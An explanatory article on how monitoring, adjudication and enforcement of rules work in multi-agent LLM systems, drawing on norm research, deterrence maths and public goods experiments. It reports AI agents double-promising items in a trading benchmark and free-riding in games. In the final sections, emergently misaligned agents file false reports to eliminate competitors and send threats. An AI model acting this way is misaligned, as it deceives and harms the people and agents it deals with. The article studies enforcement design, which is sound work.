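# Monitoring, adjudication and enforcement roles in multi-agent LLM systems

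## The three jobs and who can hold them

Monitoring, adjudication and enforcement are the three jobs that make a rule effective in a group of AI agents. Monitoring means observing what the agents do, or the records they leave, to detect possible breaches. Adjudication means deciding whether a suspected act broke the rule and who is responsible. Enforcement means imposing a consequence based on that decision, such as a fine, suspension or removal. Human societies mostly give these jobs to different people (police, courts, bailiffs), but the division is much less settled among AI agents.

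A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with memory and tools, so that it can also take actions such as posting a listing or sending a payment. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts that developers build around the model: a profile that fixes the agent's role, a memory, a way of planning, and the means to act. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another. A norm is a rule about what the agents in such a system must, may or must not do.

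Shopping is a convenient example because agents already do it. According to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), a US business-radio story, some retail sites accept agents that buy on a consumer's behalf, while others, including Amazon, block them. In a hypothetical second-hand marketplace, agents buy and sell for their owners under the norm that a seller may not promise one item to two buyers. A seller's agent with one camera promises it to buyer A for $300, then gets an offer of $400 from buyer B, promises it again, and ships it to B.

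This breach is plausible. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a test of agents that trade for their users, all five models tried to commit the same item to several buyers, even with ordinary instructions. The test ran three simulated markets of 100 agents each for 30 simulated days, then continued copies of them for seven more days under different instructions. In some copies, selected agents were under deadline pressure or were told to exploit other traders.

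### How each job can fail alone

Suppose a seller makes conflicting promises to two buyers in separate private chats, and the platform's systems register only payments and shipments. The platform may have a fair judge and a working system of fines, but no case will reach the judge. The simulated platform in *BazaarBench* had this problem. It recorded deals as complete even when the seller had made unsupported claims about stock or condition, or conflicting commitments to different buyers.

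Suppose the platform can now read both chats. The seller's agent told buyer A that the camera was "yours if you can pay by Friday", and A paid late on Friday night. A judge has to decide whether that message was a promise and whether A met its terms. It will clear a guilty seller if it mistakes the message for small talk, and it will eventually fine an innocent one if it believes every disappointed buyer. Either error can happen even when monitoring works and the platform can collect the fines it imposes.

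A correct verdict can also have no effect, for example when the seller's account is empty and its owner opens another one the next morning. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2006), a paper on designing enforcement for software agents, suggests requiring a deposit when an agent enters, or a contract that lets the institution pay fines on the agent's behalf. It also points out that a ban is useless against an agent that does not mind being excluded.

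Researchers divide the jobs slightly differently. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which a Detector notices acts that fall under a norm, an Evaluator decides whether they break it and picks the sanction, and an Executor applies the sanction. A Controller then monitors whether sanctions work, and a Legislator revises the norms. Grossi and colleagues have only two steps, check and reaction. They note that if agents may denounce one another, someone has to verify the claims, which takes something like a tribunal, but they leave that complication aside. It is hard to leave aside with LLM agents, because accusations are easy to write and can be false.

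Enforcers may also need checking, since a referee can miss an illegal move and the committee above the referee can fail to annul the game. Grossi and colleagues thought one level of enforcement was enough for software institutions because the designer programs the referee and can rely on it to behave. In a footnote, they concede that this may not hold once institutions hire outside agents to enforce their norms. An LLM monitor or judge is close to that case because the designer instructs it but does not program its every response.

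### The possible holders

The table lists the main candidates. One holder can do several jobs, and a platform often does all three.

| Holder | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow agents | Their own dealings, and what others tell them | Refuse to trade, warn others, report a breach, or pay to punish it |
| Logs and their readers | Whatever the system recorded, usually after the fact | Reconstruct events and pass the findings to someone with power to act |
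| Monitor agent | The messages or actions that its operator routes to it, often as they happen | Raise an alarm, or stop an act if it has that permission |
| Rule checker (an ordinary program) | Only the data fields that its rule mentions | Apply the same test every time, then reject the act or trigger a fixed penalty |
| Mediator | The choices that players hand over to it | Act for those players by a plan announced beforehand |
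| Platform | Everything that passes through its own systems, and little outside them | Block, fine, suspend or remove |

The party that knows about a violation often lacks the power to act on it. Buyer A knows first-hand that the camera never came, but can do little except complain. An investigator with the full logs may be able to prove that the seller made a double promise, but still have no authority over the seller. Much of the design work is getting information to a party that can act on it without also letting false claims through.

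### Blocking and sanctioning

A platform can also try to make the breach impossible by blocking it, which the older literature calls regimentation. Grossi and colleagues give the example of web shops, which deliver goods only after the buyer agrees to a card payment. A sanction instead leaves the forbidden act possible and penalizes it afterwards. The marketplace could block double promises by locking a listing as soon as the seller's agent accepts an offer.

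One reason to choose sanctions over blocking is that blocking can slow down everyone who behaves. In another of their examples, a courier who waited for each addressee to open the parcel and confirm its condition would rule out damaged deliveries but make the post unbearably slow. The locked listing has a milder form of this problem, since a buyer who never pays ties up the camera. Blocking also prevents breaches that would serve a good purpose, and it leaves no room for trust, because an agent that could not have cheated has not shown that it is trustworthy.

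Agents can also get around blocks. eBay's user agreement forbids agents that place orders without human review, and in November 2026 the company began to stop some outside agents from even browsing. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*, reports tests by the technology site The Verge in which Meta's agent Muse sometimes sent users to other sites that mirrored eBay's listings. Access was still inconsistent on 12 November. In the camera example, a lock on the listing doesn't prevent a promise made in free text in the chat window.

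### Social laws, electronic institutions and normative systems

Most of this vocabulary comes from research on multi-agent systems in the 1990s and 2000s. Researchers initially assumed that enforcement would not be a problem.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes governing agents by social laws, which are constraints that designers fix in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. The intended agents were mobile robots, and one project at Stanford planned to fill a building with about 100 of them, each with a different programmer. No single programmer could foresee every encounter, and if the robots had to negotiate each time or appeal to a central arbiter, the appeals might overwhelm the arbiter. The paper proves that on an n by n grid, robots that cannot sense one another will never collide if they all follow one fixed snaking route,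 and each reaches any goal in a number of steps that grows with n². A looser law for robots that can sense their neighbours allows much shorter trips.

These guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the laws. The theory has no monitor or judge because it assumes that nobody breaks them. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that this assumption may fail when different designers build the agents, because following some of the laws may be irrational for some of them.

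Electronic institutions dropped the assumption that agents would obey. These are software environments that anyone's agent may join, with rules that fix which roles exist and who may do what, and when. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented a runtime that could execute any institution written in its specification format. Outside agents never talk to each other directly. Each agent sends its messages to its own "governor", a piece of the infrastructure, which forwards them to a scene manager. The scene manager checks each message against the protocol for that activity, then either passes it on or returns a failure notice. In the paper's demonstration market, AMELI blocked a bid for 0 units at 18 euros from a buyer named BIGWire.

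Here one automatic test does all three jobs, and because it blocks forbidden messages, there is nothing to punish. AMELI's governors also tracked obligations, such as the duty to pay after accepting an offer, but a filter can only block messages and can't make an agent pay. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) also criticises most working systems of the time for constraining behaviour directly, which severely limited the agents' autonomy.

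Research on normative multi-agent systems instead treated norms as rules that agents can break. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines these systems as ones in which agents decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the system specifies how far agents may change them. Norms are then soft constraints, so somebody has to watch for violations and somebody has to sanction violators. The field used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to express such norms. It lets a designer state that an act is illegal but possible, and what should happen if it occurs.

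### Rules in ordinary language

A formal norm defines compliance in terms that a program can check. In a sample program by Yan and colleagues, an agent called Alice must bring about a certain state within three seconds. If she fails and is not in an emergency, she incurs a fine, which Bob must apply within two seconds or be removed from the system.

LLM agents can instead follow a rule written in English, such as "Do not promise an item unless you can deliver it." Any developer's agent can read the rule without a translation into code, and it covers cases nobody listed, such as a camera that the owner has lent to a friend. But its scope is less clear. Grossi and colleagues noted that legal norms need interpretation before software can apply them, since someone must specify what counts as, say, "personal data". The designers of a formal institution settle such questions in advance, whereas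 a marketplace with rules in English has to settle them case by case. Adjudication, which AMELI could reduce to a matching test, therefore becomes a separate job.

LLMs also do this job less consistently than programs did. Bădică and colleagues describe a trade-off between flexibility and predictability, because natural language is ambiguous and the same model may respond differently to the same prompt. A seller's agent may therefore break the norm by misreading it, and an LLM judge may give different rulings on identical facts.

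A rule written into the agents' instructions is closer to a social law, because it too depends on the agents obeying it. By itself, it neither blocks violations nor sanctions agents for them. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a written ban on collusion produced no reliable improvement among simulated firms, but automatic penalties under a public scheme of offences and consequences (a "governance graph") did.

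### When a sanction deters

How large does a sanction have to be? Take an agent that cares only about profit. Write π_N for its profit if it complies and π_C for its profit if it breaks the norm, so that the gain from the breach is Δπ = π_C − π_N. Let p be the probability that a breach leads to a sanction and S the size of the loss when it does. Breaking the norm is then worth π_C − pS on average, and complying is worth π_N. Compliance is at least as good when π_N ≥ π_C − pS, which rearranges to

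**pS ≥ Δπ**

This is the deterrence condition in the notation of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, where S includes fines and the profit an agent expects to lose while suspended.

In the camera example, the honest sale brings $300 and the double promise $400, so cheating gains the seller $100. With a detection chance p of 0.5 and a sanction of $250, the expected sanction is $125. Cheating therefore brings $400 − $125 = $275 on average, $25 less than honesty. At the same sanction, cheating becomes more profitable than honesty once p drops below 0.4.

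p depends on adjudication as well as detection. If the monitor notices half of all double promises but the judge upholds only 70% of the true cases, p is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The expected sanction falls to 87.50, and cheating is profitable again even though the monitor is as good as before. Fines that the platform cannot collect lower the expected sanction in the same way. A larger S can in principle make up for a small p, but a p of 0.1 would require a sanction of 1,000, and a seller with one camera and no deposit may not have that much to lose. The gain and the detection chance must also refer to the same period, because an agent that can cheat ten times before anyone checks has ten gains to weigh against one sanction.

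The condition requires agents to respond to expected costs, but not to care about the norm. Grossi and colleagues doubted that one could count on agents from different developers to respond this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether LLM agents do.

The basic condition also leaves out the innocent. A true positive is a rule-breaker whom the system sanctions, and a false positive is a compliant agent whom it sanctions by mistake. The true positive rate, t, is the share of rule-breakers who are caught; the false positive rate, f, is the share of compliant agents who suffer a wrongful sanction. If the sanction is the same for both, complying is worth π_N − fS and cheating is worth π_C − tS. The condition becomes

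**(t − f)S ≥ Δπ**

The fine deters cheating only to the extent that t exceeds f. If t stays at 0.5 and S at 250 but f is 0.2, honesty is worth 300 − 50 = 250 and cheating is still worth 275, so the wrongful fines alone have made cheating more profitable. If f equals t, no sanction will help, because honest sellers and cheaters then face the same expected fine. While t is still above f, the platform can restore deterrence by raising S, here to about 334. But honest sellers then lose an average of about $67 per sale to fines they did not deserve, and may well sell their cameras elsewhere.

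The damage also depends on how rare cheating is. If 50 of 1,000 sellers cheat, these rates produce 25 correct fines and 190 wrongful ones. Cutting f to 0.02 reduces wrongful fines to 19, which is still about three for every four cheats the platform catches.

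## Public goods games: agents that pay to punish one another

The deterrence condition assumes that somebody will impose the sanction. In a group without a platform or a judge, a fellow member has to do it, and usually loses something by punishing. Economists use the public goods game to study whether people will accept that loss, and researchers have since run the same game with LLM agents.

Four players get 20 tokens each. Each decides, without knowing the others' choices, how many tokens to put in a shared pot, and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, including anyone who gave nothing. In general, if each of N players starts with e tokens, player i contributes c_i and the multiplier is α, player i earns

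**π_i = (e − c_i) + α(c_1 + … + c_N) / N**

With these numbers, each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so its contributor loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the free rider ends with 20 + 24 = 44. A player therefore earns the most in a single round by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

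Many experiments add a punishment stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and can then spend tokens to reduce someone else's payoff, often removing three tokens for each one spent. Since everyone sees the exact contributions, monitoring and adjudication are trivial, and the game isolates enforcement. The free rider above gained 12 tokens by not contributing (44 instead of 32), so a certain loss of 12 would deter it, which takes four punishment tokens at this rate.

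### Who pays for the punishment

If one contributor spends all four tokens on punishing the free rider, that contributor ends the round with 20 tokens, while the other two keep 24. If the free rider then starts contributing, all three gain equally. Each would therefore prefer that someone else do the punishing, which is second-order free riding. In the last round, the punisher gains nothing from punishing. Selfish players who know this won't punish in that round, so nobody has a reason to contribute in it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, so these players never punish or contribute.

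The political scientist Robert Axelrod's answer, proposed in 1986, was to punish those who fail to punish. He called such second-order rules metanorms. *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, by Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, describes his simulation. Each agent has a boldness, which is its probability of breaking the norm, and a vengefulness, which is its probability of punishing. A breach benefits the agent that commits it and hurts all the others. Any agent that sees the breach can punish the offender, losing a little itself and hurting the offender more. Agents can also punish, on the same terms, anyone they see letting an offender off, so leniency is risky too.

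Metanorms can lead to an infinite regress, because agents that fail to punish the lenient would themselves need to be punished. Axelrod's model stops the regress by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness, so an agent is as likely to punish lenient bystanders as offenders. Real agents may not satisfy this assumption. Metanorms also require agents to see who failed to punish, which is harder than seeing who failed to contribute. Mahmoud and colleagues add that the norm collapses in long runs of the original model, because the way it replaces and mutates agents creates too much noise. Their own agents learn from their individual payoffs instead.

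Instead of punishing one another, group members can also report breaches to a platform or let a mediator make their choices. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a public goods game for LLM agents with elected managers and adjustable transparency about punishments.

### What people do

People punish far more than they would if they cared only about their own earnings. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played the four-player game above. In the main sessions they played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without, in varying order. Each punishment point took 10% off the target's earnings for the round. Points became more expensive as a player bought more of them for the same target. One point cost 1 token, five cost 9 in total and ten cost 30.

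In groups that stayed together, the average contribution in the final round was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, the averages were 1.9 without punishment and 12.3 with it. Players punished even in extra sessions where they knew they would never meet the same person twice, so hope of future gain cannot have been their only motive. Fehr and Gächter suggest anger as an explanation. In a separate questionnaire, people who imagined meeting a free rider after contributing a lot themselves gave their anger a median rating of 6 out of 7.

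Players also directed most of their punishment at those who gave less than the others. In the fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, while those above the average received few. When a group punished a player for keeping some tokens, that player gave more in the next round in 89% of cases. Groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it in the first round. They moved ahead only later, and in the final round they earned about 20% more if the groups were fixed and 10% more if they were reshuffled.

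Punishment does not always improve cooperation in human groups. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in Southern Europe, where free riders often punish contributors, and found that this antisocial punishment damaged cooperation in the standard game. In the online experiments of *The cost of noise*, people punished more when the outcome of a punishment was uncertain, but antisocial punishment also rose and cooperation did not improve. Punishment has to target the right people to support cooperation, as the false positive calculation for the camera market also implied.

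### A choice between two groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven LLM agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a richer version of the game. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in its group's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided among that group's members.

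Members of the sanctioning group then got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent either added 1 to another member's payoff or subtracted 3. Agents in the other group also got a second 20 tokens but could only keep them. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The agents saw the last five rounds of play but could not talk, and the program reshuffled their labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

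The researchers compared four conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They adapted the design from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, the source of the human figures below. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Mean contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Free-riding choices | Punishments per reward |
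|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | Near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
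| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the behaviour into four patterns. The conventional models mostly raised their contributions to a high level and kept them there. o1-mini's contributions drifted towards zero. o3-mini at low and medium effort contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and free riding. These last two models had only one run each, compared with five for the others.

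Reasoning models free-rode more overall, but the paper's subtitle overgeneralizes by calling them free-riders. o3-mini at medium effort was rigid, yet it never free-rode and always chose the group with sanctions.

Punishment drove one o1-mini agent out of the sanctioning group. It joined in round 1 and contributed 10 tokens, but the others punished it so heavily that its payoff for the round was about −10.7. It then moved to the other group and contributed nothing, explaining that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could not leave their groups, and most of them responded to punishment by giving more. When agents can leave freely, a fine can deter them only until it is heavy enough that they prefer to leave.

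Sanctions probably did not produce the conventional models' cooperation, at least not through fear of punishment. GPT-4o used rewards almost exclusively. A reward only transfers tokens, since the receiver gains exactly what the giver spends, whereas each token spent on punishment also takes three from the target, destroying four in total. In a single run of a variant that cut the target's loss from three tokens to one, Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens on average. Because the agents chose their own groups, the experiment cannot show how much the same agents would have contributed without sanctions.

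Tests of other developers' models support the finding on reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave each model 100 trials of a one-round public goods game. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 100 and its reasoning version in 2. Cooperation by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 99 to 93 with reasoning.

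Li and Shirado also tested whether models would pay to punish. In 100 trials each, GPT-4o punished a player who had wronged somebody else 98 times and o1 did so 59 times, so o1 both contributed less and punished less. The punishment result is less general than the contribution result, because the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less when they were the victim but more on behalf of a third party.

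Mixed groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents also did badly, with cooperation falling below 50% over ten rounds even though GPT-4o had started at 95%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but all-o1 groups averaged only 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't show how current models rank.

### The same game with and without punishment

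Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the game with and without punishment, the comparison needed to learn whether punishment changes contributions. The study used six sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with the same payoffs from contributing as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but each punishment point cost 1 token and removed 3 from the target. In level-k theory, a level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that each model adopts a level suited to the general type of game and keeps it, without updating its beliefs between rounds.

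In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised the final contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. The agents' contributions fell at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 15.6 to 13.6, and the 32-billion-parameter model from 8.0 to 7.5. Part of the difference is that the agents' contributions had less room to increase. Without punishment, the agents still gave 8 to 16 tokens in the final round, whereas human cooperation had nearly collapsed.

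The agents also targeted punishment poorly. At three of the six model sizes, those who contributed more received more punishment. The 32-billion model tended to punish low contributors instead. Teo treats this pattern as provisional because its direction changed with model size and its strength varied considerably with the wording of the sanction.

Teo ran two further tests to find an explanation. Human free riders sometimes punish out of revenge, so Teo measured whether agents punished in one round punished more in the next. The correlation was close to zero at every model size, between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo also kept the payoffs fixed and renamed the sanction a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". Contributions varied, but no label consistently raised or lowered them. At 14 billion parameters, the final contribution was 5.9 with "points" and 10.7 with "punishment"; at 7 billion, it was slightly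 higher with "points". Teo concludes that the sanction's economic cost, not its name, lowered contributions.

The prompts, reproduced in Teo's appendix, weaken all three results. The contribution prompt never mentions that other players can punish, so the threat of a fine could not deter agents. The punishment prompt lists the current round's contributions but no earlier punishments, so agents could not retaliate for them. The label also appears only in the punishment prompt, after agents have made that round's contributions. Agents could have noticed past punishment only through unexplained lower earnings in their history. The experiment shows that adding a punishment stage does not help agents that know so little about it, but leaves open what well-informed agents would do.

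### When the experimenter sets the price

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) instead assigned each agent a strategy. They set out to replicate a 1992 mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which punishment can sustain cooperation in large groups. In their simulation, eight agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, ate out in groups of four and split the bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish counted as free riding.

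"Reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive dish until they were punished, then ordered the cheap one from then on. "Easy-going cooperators" ordered the cheap dish and never punished. "Cooperator-punishers" ordered the cheap dish and punished agents that ordered the expensive one. "Moralists" did the same but also punished agents that failed to punish, following Axelrod's metanorm. After each meal, an agent compared its payoff π_A with a randomly chosen agent's payoff π_B and copied that agent's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^−(π_B − π_A)). If the other agent had earned 2 points more, the chance of copying was about 88%.

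The outcome depended on who set the costs of punishment. When Warnakulasuriya and colleagues let the language model set them, reluctant cooperators took over the population with either starting mix. When they fixed the loss to the punished agent at three or six times the punisher's cost, moralists and cooperator-punishers drove the reluctant cooperators out. They suggest that the model chose penalties (S in the deterrence condition) too small to make free riding unprofitable.

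The evidence is thin because each of the six settings had only one run of ten meals, and the copying involved a good deal of chance. The agents also followed their assigned strategies almost perfectly, so the runs show when punishing strategies spread but don't show whether an LLM agent would choose to punish. The practical lesson for designers is to set the size of the penalty in the rules instead of leaving it to the agents.

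### Do the studies conflict?

These experiments tested different things, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Punishment transformed the human groups, did nothing for the Qwen agents and decided the outcome in the restaurant. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied which group agents join and how they behave there, Teo studied the effect of adding a punishment stage that the contribution prompt did not mention, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues studied which ready-made strategy earns the most.

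None of them shows LLM agents contributing more because a peer might fine them. Llama's behavior did not change when punishment was weaker, and Qwen's results were flat. Both findings suggest that a model's default inclination matters more than the threat of punishment. In a proper test, agents would learn about punishment before they contribute, then see what they lost and why. The same agents would also play without the punishment stage.

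Contributions alone can mislead, so payoffs should be counted too. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four open models exchange one-word messages in a public goods game with punishment. The messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. They report that agents who signalled good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4.0 instead of 1.6, messages raised both contributions and payoffs, but four players face no dilemma at that multiplier because each gets back every token they contribute.

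### Exclusion instead of fines

Members can also expel a free rider. This can remove the second-order problem, because expulsion may leave the remaining members better off. In the opening example, three contributors share their pot with a free rider and earn 24 tokens each. Without the free rider, they divide the 96 tokens three ways and earn 32 each, so they have a reason to expel the free rider even without anger or metanorms.

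But the advantage depends on the kind of good. If each token in the pot gives every member 0.4 tokens regardless of group size, as a street lamp gives each neighbour the same light however many live nearby, the three still earn 24 after the expulsion, so exclusion can work only as a threat. Fehr and Gächter cite a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which this threat is credible, and selfish players who can ostracise one another cooperate in every round of a repeated dilemma except the last.

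Exclusion can be temporary. Mahmoud and colleagues discuss file-sharing networks in which peers block a member that downloads without uploading. A short block may not outweigh the gain from cheating, while a long one deprives the network of uploads from a member that would have reformed sooner. Because no single length suits every agent, they propose adapting the punishment to each agent's recent record and punishing repeat offenders more harshly.

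Expulsion works only if agents can recognise one another from round to round, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately prevented by reshuffling the labels. It must also leave the expelled agent worse off. In their game, an agent outside the sanctioning group could contribute nothing and still earn at least 40 tokens a round, and o1-mini's agents mostly chose to be outside that group anyway.

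## Simulated markets and fisheries: agents that report one another to a platform

A group that expels a free rider has to agree on the decision and carry it out. A platform can take over both tasks by letting any agent report any other and removing the guilty ones itself. Accusers then no longer sacrifice their own payoff to punish others, which avoids the problem of costly punishment, but they can accuse a competitor falsely as easily as truthfully.

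Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested such a system in three simulated environments where half of the agents were bad. A run lasted up to 15 rounds. Each round, an agent could report any number of others, once each, with a free-text reason. Agents were instructed that everyone was responsible for reporting violations and that a report could get its target banned. A banned agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

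### The three environments

In the social media environment, 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertised a product. A small language model then played 64 simulated users, each of whom voted for a favourite post or abstained. An agent's reward was the number of votes it received. Agents saw only the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts from the previous round. The rules came from Meta's advertising policies and prohibited deceptive claims and discriminatory ads, among other things.

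The chatbot environment paired agents at random and gave both the same user request. Five simulated users voted on the answers, and the winner earned one point. The rules for agents came from OpenAI's policies and covered harmful content, privacy, deception and accuracy.

In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that held at most 3,000 fish. Each could catch up to 100 per round, and everyone saw everyone else's catch. If P fish remained after the harvest, the stock grew by 0.3 × P × (1 − P/3,000). Growth peaks at 225 fish per round, when the lake is half full, so 20 agents can each take about 11 fish per round indefinitely. If all 20 take 100 from a full lake, the stock falls to 1,000, recovers to 1,200 and is gone after the next harvest. The rules, from a United Nations code for fisheries, called for agents to fish sustainably and report their catches honestly.

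### Two ways to make a bad agent

The main experiments used Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba with 80 billion parameters. To make agents that were bad by accident, Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples involved marketing, fishing or filing reports. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The good agents received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so the extra training alone can't explain a difference between the two groups.

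Ye and Steinhardt used prompts to make some agents deliberately bad. The mildest prompt told the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethics, but did not mention reporting. A stronger one hinted that the enforcement system could be used to eliminate competitors, and the strongest told the agent to invent justifications for reports. The good agents in these runs had a friendly prompt that told them to report any violations they saw.

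After each run, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini read what the agents had written, including their reasoning, and flagged those that had broken a rule. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents, but missed 20–24% of the violators that the other judge found. A report counted as false if gpt-5-mini had not flagged its target, so some of the "false" reports below may have been justified.

### False reports against competitors

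Ye and Steinhardt started with a mechanism they call Naive, which removes an agent as soon as anyone reports it. In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents. As a result, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

No one had trained the bad agents to do this. Some stated their motive in their reasoning. One planned to report agents with similar products "to eliminate competition", and another chose to report Agent 58 because its product seemed to be a direct competitor. A few also sent private messages threatening competitors or asking other agents to report someone.

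In early tests, the chatbot agents rarely thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt told them to consider how to improve their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Mentioning competition and reporting together may have increased the number of false reports. The instruction doesn't explain the difference between good and bad agents, because both received it.

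The main findings held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. In the social media environment, false reports also increased when they doubled the fine-tuning data to 20,000 examples. Adding more competitors made no clear difference.

In the fishery, by contrast, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. In the two markets, an agent gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not. In the fishery, an agent that catches 100 fish takes almost half of the 225 that can regrow in a round, so even a selfish agent benefits when the greediest ones are removed.

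This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since removing a modest fisher also leaves more fish for the others. Overfishing may also be easier to recognise than a deceptive ad, because everyone's catch is a public number. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Reports in the fishery weren't always accurate, either. Agents with the mildest bad prompt filed so many false reports that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

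### Five ways to handle a report

The other four mechanisms use a verifier, a model that checks reports during the run. Ye and Steinhardt chose Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run cheaply on a large platform. The verifier's input is the rules, the target's visible actions from the last three rounds and the accuser's reason. It returns 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 for an uncertain case and 0 for no violation.

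Under **Checked**, the platform removes the target only if the verifier returns 1. This protects many innocent agents, but the platform pays for a check on every report, and an accuser whose report fails can file another in the next round at no cost.

**Backfire** also removes the accuser if the verifier rejects the report. This rule quickly removes serial false accusers, but it also removes honest agents that make a single mistaken report or whose correct report the verifier wrongly rejects.

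**RepVote** instead keeps a track record for each accuser. If the verifier has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the agent's reputation is

**ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)**

with α = 2 and β = 1. This is a Bayesian estimate of how often the agent's reports are valid. It treats newcomers as if they had already filed two valid reports and one false one, so they start at 2/3.

Each report adds the accuser's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. The verifier checks the target only when that score reaches 2/3. The platform then updates each accuser's reputation and resets the score to zero. A single report from a newcomer is just enough to trigger a check.

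An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true and false reports. If it files two valid reports for every false one, its reputation stays at 2/3, and each new accusation is still enough on its own to trigger a check.

**EscRepVote** counters this by making each false report count more than the one before. The first counts as k false reports, the second as 2k, and so on:

**ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))**

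Ye and Steinhardt set k = 3. After a false report, EscRepVote only gives the agent's later reports less weight, whereas Backfire can remove the agent.

### An agent with five valid and five false reports

The table compares RepVote and EscRepVote for an agent with five reports that the verifier upheld and five that it rejected. It also includes an intermediate rule that counts every false report three times but does not escalate the penalty.

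| Rule | Reputation | Reports of this weight needed for a check | Valid reports needed to offset five false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 | 2 | 10 |
| Threefold penalty | 7/23 ≈ 0.30 | 3 | 30 |
| EscRepVote | 7/53 ≈ 0.13 | 6 | 90 |

The agent's next accusation falls short of the 2/3 threshold under all three rules, so it will not trigger a check unless the target's suspicion score is already high enough. One more accuser with the same record is enough to trigger a check under RepVote, while EscRepVote requires five more. The suspicion score carries over between rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt describe no decay, so an agent could apparently reach the threshold alone by repeating its accusation for six rounds.

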